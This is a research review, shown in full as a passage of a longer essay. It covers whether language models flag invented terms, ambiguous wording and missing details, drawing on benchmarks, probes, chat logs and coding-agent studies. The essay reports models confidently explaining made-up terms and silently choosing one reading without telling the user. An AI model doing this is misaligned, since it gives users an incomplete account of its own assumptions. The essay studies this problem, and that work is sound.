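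The answer keys are the other main weakness. One author reviewed 27 questions and judged that 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source. The checking models had disagreed on most of the 27, so the overall share of bad questions is probably lower. Removing the 14 barely changed the rankings. Even the Trademarks question is debatable, because trademark law can also protect a listed name against confusingly similar ones. The keys for the made-up vocabulary seem more reliable, since DeepSeek V4 Flash matched them 97% of the time when given the source definitions.

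It is also unclear how often the problem arises in practice, because Wu and Xiao designed their questions to provoke it. On two established contract tasks, adding definitions improved scores by at most 0.3 points for finding clauses and 1.1 points for identifying what a contract implies.

### Asking whether a term exists

An invented term is a simpler test, because any confident account of its meaning must be a guess. "Emergent misgeneralization", for example, combines two real terms from AI research. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Goal misgeneralization happens when a model pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. When a forum user asked Gemini, Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT what "emergent misgeneralization" was, all three defined it confidently, but their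 definitions varied from one attempt to the next. Another user thought the answers were reasonable and would only have liked them to mention that a more established term exists. A third admitted that they had automatically read the phrase as "emergent misalignment".

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented over 62,000 terms by recombining parts of real names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of more than two trillion tokens. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when or where it originated. An LLM judge decided whether each response declined to answer. The table shows how often seven model configurations treated an invented term as real, based on a subset of about a thousand.

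| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

When asked whether invented terms existed, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never said they did, but when asked what the terms meant, it explained about a third of them. As the hypothesis predicts, the model usually answers correctly when the user raises the possibility of a defect but often goes along with a question that assumes the term is real.

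Larger models did not reliably do better. Llama 3's 70B version explained 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8B version. The models that most often declined to explain invented terms, including Llama 3.1 8B and the two small Qwen models, also tended to decline more often on common real terms. Part of their success therefore comes from declining more often in general.

The scoring is debatable in places. One invented term, "levamisole dermatitis", combines a real drug with a real condition, so a doctor could sensibly take it to mean dermatitis caused by the drug. Under Jung and Gonen's categories, a response that guesses a term's meaning from its parts can still count as declining. So can a response that accepts the term as real but gives no date or place for it, although that is closer to silent resolution.

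Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots decline to answer, presumably because the search finds nothing, but this depends on what is online. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how researchers published false information about an invented disease and chatbots then presented the disease as real. Because the chatbots had a source to draw on, this is a case of trusting bad sources rather than filling a gap.

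### Invented details in medical cases

A reviewer usually meets an unfamiliar term in the middle of a longer text, where the user has not asked about it. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this situation in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks*. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one fabricated test, sign or illness, and had physicians check them. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

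On average, six models elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of their responses. Adding a warning designed to reduce such errors to the prompt lowered the average to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference, so random variation in the models' output was not the main cause.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, a higher rate than GPT-4o's. When the prompt included a warning, GPT-5's rate fell to under 8%, much lower than GPT-4o's. GPT-5 evidently had enough information to suspect most of these terms, but it usually did not use that information without a warning. Every case contained a fabrication, so these rates do not show whether the warning also made GPT-5 doubt real tests.

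GPT-5 also did well when the prompt let it mark a term as unknown. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) tested 57 models by giving them the names of 200 invented species and asking what group each belonged to. The prompt allowed "NA" for an unknown species, and GPT-5 used it correctly 97.5% of the time. Across all the models, 34% of responses assigned an invented species to a group, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 92%.

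The "NA" option may explain much of GPT-5's better performance, but the tasks also differed in where the invention appeared. The invented species was the whole subject of the question, while the invented medical detail was one item among many real ones. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 45 orthodontics questions that contained an invented protocol, product, person or other detail. The invention was the subject of 20 questions and appeared within an otherwise realistic question in the other 25. The models gave answers that could have affected treatment in 29% of responses to the first group and 25% of responses to the second. Hiding the invention among real details made little difference here, though the two groups contained different kinds of inventions.

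Most of the responses contained no sign of doubt. A program searched all 225 for 36 patterns of cautious wording and found matches in 50. Claude Opus 4.5 used such wording in 42% of its responses and Llama 3.3 in 9%. Even these rates may overstate how often the models flagged the invention, because the cautious wording could have referred to something else.

### Nonsense questions and what counts as a flag

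Results vary more between companies on BullshitBench v2, Peter Gostev's set of 100 questions that use real terminology in ways that make no sense. Arena, which ranks AI models, published results for 88 model configurations in 2026. Three LLM judges classified each response as clearly rejecting the question, partly recognizing the problem or accepting the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each rejected 48%, DeepSeek V3.2 13% and GPT-4o mini 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the judges, although the final score averaged all three.

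A model can flag an invented term and still get a low score. Ashita Orbis's *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* quotes a response in which Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term and then offered a possible definition. All three judges gave it zero, though a user who wanted help with a draft containing the phrase would have learned of the problem and had a possible meaning to work with. The benchmark therefore measures refusal to go along with nonsense more than it measures flagging.

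More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it made clear rejections less common. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, which is consistent with the drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found. In Jung and Gonen's test, by contrast, GPT-OSS 20B explained fewer invented terms with more reasoning. However, at the medium setting it often ran out of space before answering, and the published rates exclude those attempts.

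Arena also takes the results as evidence that companies can train models to reject nonsense. Claude Opus 4.1 clearly rejected 43% of the questions, less than half the rate of the later Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some very large models from other companies stayed below 15%, so size alone can't explain the differences. The results support the training part of the hypothesis but don't show which stage of training matters. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that had only learned to object more often would also score well.

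## Whether models notice the ambiguities they do not mention

Models that explain an invented term often deny that the term exists when asked directly. Several studies have looked for the same inconsistency with ambiguity by comparing how a model responds to an unclear sentence with what it can report about that sentence when asked.

### From AmbiEnt to later models

The first large test suggested that models could report very little of the ambiguity in a text. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a dataset of 1,645 sentence pairs. Linguists decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In about a third of the pairs, the answer depended on how the sentences were read. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married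 to each other, but not if each is married to someone else.

GPT-4 received four worked examples and a prompt stating that the sentence was ambiguous, and had to write a clear version for each reading. Crowdworkers accepted 32% of its attempts, compared with about 90% of the linguists' versions. The task tested whether GPT-4 could find an ambiguity it had been told about, not whether it could detect one unprompted.

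A second test used true-or-false statements, such as that a sentence "may mean" or "can only mean" a particular reading. For 76% of the pairs of readings, GPT-4 agreed that the sentence could mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second. It may mostly have been agreeing with whatever it read. GPT-4 scored 63% overall, compared with 50% for a model that always answered "True", which would contradict itself on every pair.

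Liu and colleagues also checked whether a model's predictions allow for both readings, even if the model can't state them. They had each model continue a clear version of the sentence, d, 100 times. They then measured how much less probable each continuation, c, became after the ambiguous original, a:

average of log P(c | d) − log P(c | a)

A small value means that text that would follow from that reading is still plausible after the ambiguous sentence. The comparison sentence swapped one noun in the original for a related one, such as "library" for "school". On 81% of the examples, FLAN-T5's values were smaller for every true reading than for the swapped sentence. GPT-3 managed this on 76% and LLaMA on 69%, where guessing would give 33%. Yet crowdworkers accepted none of FLAN-T5's written disambiguations, 2% of GPT-3's and 10% of LLaMA's. This fits the earlier calculation about pre-training.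 The swapped noun was an easy comparison, though, since text about libraries fits badly after a sentence about schools, regardless of any ambiguity.

Later models have not clearly solved the problem. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 62 of the ambiguous AmbiEnt items, with prompts that let them answer "Ambiguous". With one prompt, neither model gave that answer for any item. With another, GPT-4o gave it for 21% of the items and Llama for 2%.

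Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, collected 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences. In one, a man admires a *dujuan* on a branch, which could be a cuckoo or an azalea. When models had to label sentences as ambiguous or clear, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 62.6 out of 100 on a measure that weights both kinds of sentence equally. A small classifier trained on the dataset scored 91.8, although it may have learned the annotators' writing style as much as it learned to recognize ambiguity. DeepSeek-R1 reached 87.0 when its prompt included retrieved material and worked examples, so some of its errors may have come from not knowing what the annotators counted as ambiguous.

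### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie compared whether models recognise ambiguity with how they respond to it, using the same questions for both. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, annotated to show which have more than one answer. The sample had 425 clear questions and 575 ambiguous ones, such as "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on the film version. The dataset also includes 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous questions, each limited to one reading.

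Ten models answered the questions, and Su and Cardie scored the answers for accuracy. In a separate setting, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. An LLM judge also recorded whether each response from the first setting contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. The table shows results for six of the models without retrieved text.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Clarifying question when answering ambiguous questions | Clarifying question when answering clear questions |
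|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models recognised about 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions. When answering questions, however, they almost never asked what the user meant, and they refused even less often. Haiku asked most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions.

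The second column shows that this recognition is much weaker than it first appears. Qwen2.5-14B called ambiguous and clear questions ambiguous almost equally often, so its judgments are hardly any help in telling them apart. Haiku is only slightly better, and when answering, it asked for clarification on clear questions at least as often as on ambiguous ones. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguish the two kinds somewhat, with a d′ of about 0.6. GPT-4 has a similar d′ of about 0.5, so its results differ mainly because it has a higher threshold for calling a question ambiguous.

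The rewrites show the same bias. GPT-4.1 called 52% of them ambiguous, although they were written to have only one reading. Some of these judgments may be right, because AmbigQA's annotators missed some readings.

Su and Cardie repeated their tests with Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. They also made most models less likely to call a question ambiguous. GPT-4o did so for 62% of ambiguous questions, down from 80%, and for 36% of clear ones, down from 62%. Su and Cardie think that models treat a supporting passage as a sign that the question has an answer, without checking whether it has several. That seems largely right, although GPT-4o became slightly better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, with d′ rising from 0.55 to 0.68.

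Clarifying questions became even rarer with the passages. Haiku's rate fell to 2.4% on ambiguous questions and 0.5% on clear ones. It asked only about 14 and 2 clarifying questions respectively, but these were more concentrated on the ambiguous questions than before. A person who asks for comments on a document also supplies plenty of text that seems to support an answer, so the passages' effect may carry over to reviewing.

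The figures for behaviour probably overstate how often the models gave no sign of the ambiguity. If a model replies that Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 *Jungle Book* and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one, the user learns that the question was ambiguous, but under the judge's categories this is a plain answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which examines AI agents that write research reports, uses a better scheme. It separates responses into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and those that show no sign of a problem.

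The judge also seems not to have followed its own rules consistently. It recorded answers in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions, clarifying questions in 0.3% and refusals in none. It should therefore have classified at least 99.2% of the responses as answers only, but it put just 91.7% in that category. This gap of at least 7.5 percentage points is larger than any model's rate of asking for clarification on ambiguous questions.

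The models date from 2023 to 2025. Their exact versions are uncertain, because the text lists Claude 3.5 models and one appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models. No one appears to have repeated the tests in all three settings on current models.

The closest follow-up, *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models can produce the different answers to an ambiguous question. It used AmbigQA with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and two Qwen3 models. For 100 questions with carefully checked annotations, the study asked each model once to list every plausible answer, then compared the list with the valid answers the model could give to clear versions of the question. GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 68 out of 100, GPT-5.4 mini 59 and Qwen3-4B 23. Sampling GPT-5.5's answer to the question 50 times, instead of asking for a list, gave a lower score of 62. Current large models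 can evidently list several readings on request, but these scores do not measure how often they mention them when a user just wants an answer.

### Resolving a pronoun or flagging it

Shore and colleagues studied a simpler kind of ambiguity in 1,930 short sentences, each with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", "he" is almost certainly Matthew, but in "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", either person could be moving. Each model had to identify who the pronoun referred to, and the prompts varied in how much attention they drew to ambiguity.

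| Reader and prompt | Ambiguous sentences flagged | Clear sentences resolved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78.5% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o, question only | 22.9% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o, may answer "Ambiguous" | 83.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o, asked whether "the ambiguity here" can be resolved | 99.6% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, question only | 3.7% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, may answer "Ambiguous" after reasoning in steps | 75.2% | 42.9% |
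| o3, may answer "Ambiguous" | 73.2% | 41.6% |

Shore and colleagues conclude that models can resolve pronouns or detect ambiguity, but not both at once. This may just be the usual trade-off between detection and false alarms, because the prompts seem to have mostly changed how readily the models flagged anything. When one prompt presupposed an ambiguity by referring to "the ambiguity here", GPT-4o flagged nearly everything.

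The scoring partly explains why people appear to escape the trade-off. They could answer "probably Matthew", which counted as a flag on an ambiguous sentence and as a correct answer on a clear one. Someone who always gave the right name with "probably" in front would have scored 100% on both. When the models were offered "Ambiguous" as an answer, they had to choose between that word and a name. If only "definitely" counts as resolving a clear sentence, people score 50.9%, which is still ahead of GPT-4o's 41.9% but by much less than the table suggests.

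GPT-4o flagged 23% of the ambiguous sentences even when the prompt didn't mention ambiguity. In a related test with five possible answers, it gave the same answer three times on 40% of the ambiguous sentences and 43% of the clear ones, so repeating the question and checking for inconsistent answers would have been a poor way to find the ambiguous sentences it didn't flag.

The effect of inviting a model to answer "Ambiguous" depends on the task. The invitation led GPT-4o to flag 83% of the ambiguous pronouns but produced no flags on the AmbiEnt items.

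*Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) found an even sharper contrast between prompts. In one of its 44 main sentences, an engineer attaches an engine to a boxcar and sends "it" somewhere. "It" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form, and earlier experiments found that people tend to prefer the train. Two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, almost never chose "any of the above" when given that option alongside the three objects. But when asked whether "it" was ambiguous, both models answered yes every time.

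The models correctly called the pronoun clear in 97.7% of simple sentences such as "The chef prepared the dish and served it", so they were not just saying yes out of habit. But those sentences were very easy. "Any of the above" is also a slightly odd answer for a reader who thinks the engine is the most likely meaning but accepts that there are others.

The models had more trouble finding the train. When they had to list every possible referent, they included the train only about 11% of the time, but when the prompt asked whether "it" could be the train, they agreed about 60% of the time. Aya agreed about as often when the engineer had *detached* the engine, which leaves no train to send. Naming a reading can therefore make a model accept it even when the sentence doesn't allow it, which weakens any test that supplies the reading in the question.

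### Reading ambiguity from a model's internal activity

A probe avoids this difficulty because it doesn't involve asking the model anything. As a model processes a question, each layer represents the text as thousands of numbers. Zhang and colleagues averaged these numbers over the words of a question and trained a probe to detect ambiguity from the averages. The signal appeared within the first five layers. Three of the numbers were enough to detect it in Llama 3.1 8B, and one was enough in Mistral 7B and in Gemma 7B.

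They then changed those few numbers while the models read 500 ambiguous questions they had previously answered outright. Llama abstained or asked for clarification on 52% of the AmbigQA questions, Mistral on 18% and Gemma on 13%. Changing the numbers in the opposite direction made the models answer some questions on which they had abstained.

The result doesn't establish that these numbers stand for ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues found the direction to push in by comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones on which the model had abstained. The direction mixes ambiguity with abstention, so pushing along it might make a model abstain on any question. Their check for side effects on clear questions tested whether the probe misfired, not whether pushing made the model abstain.

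The probe may also partly detect differences in wording, because the clear questions are rewrites of the ambiguous ones with extra detail. For example, the clear version of "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" adds the word "NBA".

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by comparing probes with a classifier that only counts words. They used six recent open-weight models and questions that couldn't be answered from the information given. In one dataset, each question appears twice, once with a passage that contains a fact needed to answer it and once with a similar passage that lacks that fact. The word counter did no better than chance on that dataset, with an AUROC of 0.48. Across the mathematics and passage datasets, it trailed the probes by 0.44 to 0.72. A probe trained on one passage dataset also worked on another, with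 an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.90.

This matters for omissions as well as ambiguities. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) argues that ambiguity tends to be easy to notice, because the competing readings are present in the request, while missing information leaves no such trace. The claim about ambiguity seems too optimistic for a word like "attendance" in the clinic report. Missing information leaves no such trace in the text, but Kamiński and colleagues found one in the model's activity, at least when a question makes clear which fact is needed.

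The signal did not carry over to conversations in which a user revealed the details of a task one message at a time. At the layers where they had worked best, probes trained on single questions scored 0.20 to 0.55 in three of four models, which is chance or worse. New probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, but counting the words in the user's messages gave 0.91. So a high probe score alone is weak evidence that a model represents the problem rather than just the vocabulary that goes with it.

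Other work suggests that models may handle ambiguous words and general words differently. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) used invented words, some with two separate senses and some with one broad meaning. Adding a word that settled the sense changed the activity in the middle layers, while adding a more specific word to a broad term changed it little. The study suggests that the model has to settle on a sense but can leave a general term general, though the specific words may also have been too similar to the broad term for the probe to detect a change. If the first explanation is right, a model could commit to one sense of "attendance" before it starts writing.

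*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) compares ways of finding ambiguous questions. Making small changes to a question and measuring the effect, with or without access to the model's internals, worked better than collecting several answers or paraphrases. This is further evidence that other methods can recover information that ordinary answers don't show.

None of these readouts identifies the unclear word or its competing meanings, and a user would need both in a flag. Kamiński and colleagues also say their results show only what a classifier can read from the activity, not what causes a model to abstain.

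### Missed, left unmentioned or judged harmless

Some models in Su and Cardie's study probably failed to flag ambiguities because they did not know more than one answer. Tang and colleagues point out that a model that has learned about only one *Jungle Book* film has no second answer to consider. Su and Cardie's rewrites, about 4.3 for each ambiguous question, roughly measure how many answers each model knew. GPT-4.1 answered 55% of them correctly, or about 2.4 per question, so it often knew more than one answer and gave only one. Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.5% correctly, or about 0.8 per question, so it would often have had no other answer to mention.

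However, a reviewer can flag "attendance" as unclear without knowing how many patients came, just as a model could warn that there are two films without knowing the cast of either. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model recognises but cannot answer.

GPT-4.1's results only moderately favour the second explanation, that it noticed the ambiguity and didn't mention it. The judging prompt defined ambiguity and suggested places to look for it, such as different entities and time periods, so a model could find a second reading under that prompt without having considered it when answering. Su and Cardie attribute the gap to the rewards used in training, but their explanation assumes that the model considered the second reading both when judging and when answering.

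The pronoun experiments have the same limitation. GPT-4o could clearly identify many of the ambiguities it had not flagged, but the prompts that led it to do so also lowered its threshold for reporting ambiguity. In the engine and boxcar example, the models recognized the ambiguity immediately, which suggests that they had noticed it without mentioning it. The train example and GPT-4's failures on AmbiEnt are better examples of missed readings. On AmbiEnt, GPT-4 couldn't describe the ambiguity even when told that there was one.

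The internal evidence makes it more likely that models notice and say nothing, because it doesn't depend on a leading question. It is strongest for missing facts, where the word counter failed. Kamiński and colleagues also measured the share of questions that four models handled correctly, either by refusing unanswerable questions or by answering the others correctly. That share rose from 32–43% normally to 58–66% after a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary. Needless refusals lower this share, so the instruction did more than make the models cautious. Models can also identify ambiguity when doing so serves a goal in their instructions, which is hard to explain if they never notice it.

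The third explanation, that models judge the ambiguity harmless, has hardly been tested. Most of these studies used trivia questions or sentences about nobody in particular, where a wrong guess does no harm and a careful person might not mention the second reading either. Researchers could test this explanation with pairs of sentences that contain the same unclear pronoun but differ in stakes, such as "Ruth told Anna that she should try the soup" and "Ruth told Anna that she should stop taking the tablets." If a model doesn't mention the ambiguity in the first sentence because it judges it harmless, it should flag the ambiguity in the second.

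## What happens when people use these models

Researchers wrote or chose most of the unclear sentences in the experiments so far. Records of ordinary use avoid that artificiality, but nobody has established which of the recorded requests were unclear or what the users meant. Researchers can therefore tell from these records that an assistant asked few questions, but not whether it should have asked more.

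### Clarification in chat logs

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) counted how often each side of a conversation tried to clear up what the other meant. The chats with AI assistants came from Bing Chat and from WildChat, whose users shared their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's models. For comparison, the researchers used MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled every message, and its labels matched the researchers' own reasonably well on a small sample.

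| Share of messages | AI as the assistant | Person as the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that language models were three times less likely than humans to clarify, but the humans in that comparison were the models' own users, who had a different role in the conversation. The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ clarified in 2% of their messages, the same rate as the AI assistants. Their customers mostly wanted things like a hotel or a train, which require only a few standard details. A person answering WildChat's more open-ended requests might clarify more often, but WildChat has no human answers to compare.

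The long answers are also hard to interpret, because the label covers both answers that give two readings of a request and answers full of unrequested advice.

Users' later messages are better evidence that something went wrong. In the AI chats, 18% of user messages corrected a misunderstanding and 5% reworded an earlier request, compared with 3% and 4% in MultiWOZ. (The paper also describes a 10.7% rate of restarted sessions as higher than the rate of corrections, so the 18% and 5% may be swapped.) The chance that a WildChat user would correct or reword something rose from 12% to 30% if they had done so in their previous message.

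*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified WildChat's user messages differently. It found that 26.5% retried an earlier request with feedback and 4.8% retried one without feedback. Among messages that did not open a conversation, about 43% were retries. Many of these users may have discovered what they wanted only after seeing a first draft, in which case no clarifying question would have prevented the retry.

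Both counts also miss the cases that matter most in a review, where the model silently resolves an ambiguity and the user doesn't notice. The manager who reads that a fifth more people now use the clinic has no reason to object, so the log doesn't record the problem.

The WildChat figures are also old. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the collection covers April 2023 to May 2024 and consists mainly of conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. To test later models, Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a set of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. They trained a model to predict from the request alone whether the user would later have to correct, clarify or follow up. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took the expected initiative on only 2% of the requests that called for it and correctly held back on 96% of the others.

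The standard is debatable, though. "What causes tailbone pain?" supposedly needed a clarifying question, but a medical website would answer it without asking one. The forecaster was also only modestly better than chance, although the test kept only requests it had forecast correctly.

### How often coding agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running programs, and used Claude to classify them. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The paper's text gives no rates, but the software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

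Most of these stops had little to do with unclear wording. Claude Code was clarifying a vague or incomplete request in 13% of them. In others it needed test results (21%), credentials (12%) or approval (11%). In the largest group (35%), it offered the user a choice between approaches, which could be a response to an unclear request or a matter of taste. If the same proportions hold on the hardest tasks, Claude Code asked about a vague request in about 2% of turns, or about 8% if every offered choice is counted as a response to an unclear request.

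Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous and has an interest in showing that this works, but it warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. It also warns that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often Claude stops. Claude has more occasions to stop during a complex task, so stopping more often on these tasks doesn't show that it recognised which requests were unclear.

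*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask about gaps in their instructions. It used 300 database and software tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed or obscured. One task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated colleague, which answered only if the question addressed one of the planted gaps.

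| Model | Gaps resolved, database tasks | Questions on target, database tasks | Gaps resolved, software tasks | Questions on target, software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

No model resolved even half of the gaps in the software tasks, although every model could ask about them. Some off-target questions may have been sensible ones that the designers hadn't anticipated.

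The effect on finished work was much larger. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the details, but only 39% when it had to ask for them. The test's design accounts for part of this drop, because it was stricter than most real requests. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never complete by guessing, and an agent had to resolve every gap to succeed. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each of four independent gaps would resolve all four only 13% of the time.

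Another result helps explain why agents miss gaps. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database requests but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. A company's records might well define a "quick" pit stop, so an agent can't know the definition is missing until it has checked them.

Agents also differ in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 sessions on simulated office tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 of 100. GPT-5.2's questions tended to be specific, such as whether to use data from the first quarter of the fiscal year or the calendar year. Claude's were broader, such as what format the user wanted.

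The newest models do well when told to clarify first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each paying the freelancer at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and questioned a simulated client until it was ready to start. One copy of the agent then wrote the software, while another answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions and delivered fully working software for 67 of the 100 jobs. Claude Opus 5 scored 84% and delivered fully working software for 63.

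These scores may slightly overstate GPT-6 Astra's ability, because Li and colleagues also used it to work out the requirements from the original client conversations. More importantly, every agent had instructions to clarify critical details. The results show that current models can find out what a client wants, but not how often they would try without being told to.

### Whether people want to be asked

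The way people divide work with coding agents is the best argument for letting the agent make sensible guesses. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the decisions made in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A typical prompt led to about ten actions. Someone who delegates this much doesn't want a message about every file name, and a study that counted every unmentioned choice as a fault would greatly exaggerate the problem.

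There is less evidence that people find clarifying questions tiresome. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. This group felt better understood and was more satisfied, with an average rating of 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the other group. Only 17% agreed that answering had taken extra effort.

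However, the researchers had made the questions easy to like. They picked the best of three candidate questions for each topic and offered two answers to choose from. People might react very differently to a vague question, or to the tenth in a row. The participants were also making decisions about invented situations, so a bad plan would not have affected them.

The questions had an unexpected drawback. Each participant received three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one example, the user needed a smart lock within a week and, when asked, said they preferred to install it themselves. The assistant recommended a lock they could install themselves but that would take two weeks to arrive.

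| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions accepted more plans overall, including faulty ones. They accepted a faulty plan 60% of the time when the fault concerned a topic they had been asked about, and 43% of the time when it concerned another topic. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic feels settled once the assistant has asked about it and followed the answer. But the plans also matched these participants' preferences better, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, a manager who has just told a reviewer that "attendance" counts people may read the rest of the review less critically.

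In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people who used an assistant that asked about their situation also mostly gave the details it requested. Those who used an ordinary assistant were more likely to change the subject or end the conversation early, though some who left early may have done so because they already had their answer.

### An audit of mathematics problems

A sensible guess is riskier in research mathematics, where a small change in a definition can change the answer. In the 2026 essay *Frontier LLMs Refuse Too Little, or RLHF Considered Harmful*, the mathematician Igor Rivin argues that leading models repair faulty problems without telling the user. The essay is a practitioner's report rather than a controlled study, and it promotes Polya, a tool that checks whether problems are well posed.

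The first example asks for the order of the monodromy group of dY/dz = AY, followed by the word "where" and a large matrix. The monodromy group describes how the equation's solutions change when one follows them around the points where the equation breaks down. The problem does not identify the matrix as A. It probably is A, as Rivin acknowledges, but it could also be A² or log A, which would give a different equation. The models took it to be A and worked out an answer without mentioning the assumption. The assumption is reasonable, and one sentence stating it would have been enough. Rivin does not say how many models or attempts this describes.

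The second example concerns "stable pairs" on a curve. Each pair consists of a sheaf E of rank r (a geometric object spread over the curve) and a map into E that covers it except at finitely many points, where the failures have total length ℓ. The task is to find the dimension of the fibre of "the natural projection" to the space of ℓ points on the curve. Rivin lists four defects that affect the answer: "stable pairs" has at least three definitions, and the problem doesn't construct the projection, specify the number system, or give the curve's genus (roughly, its number of holes).

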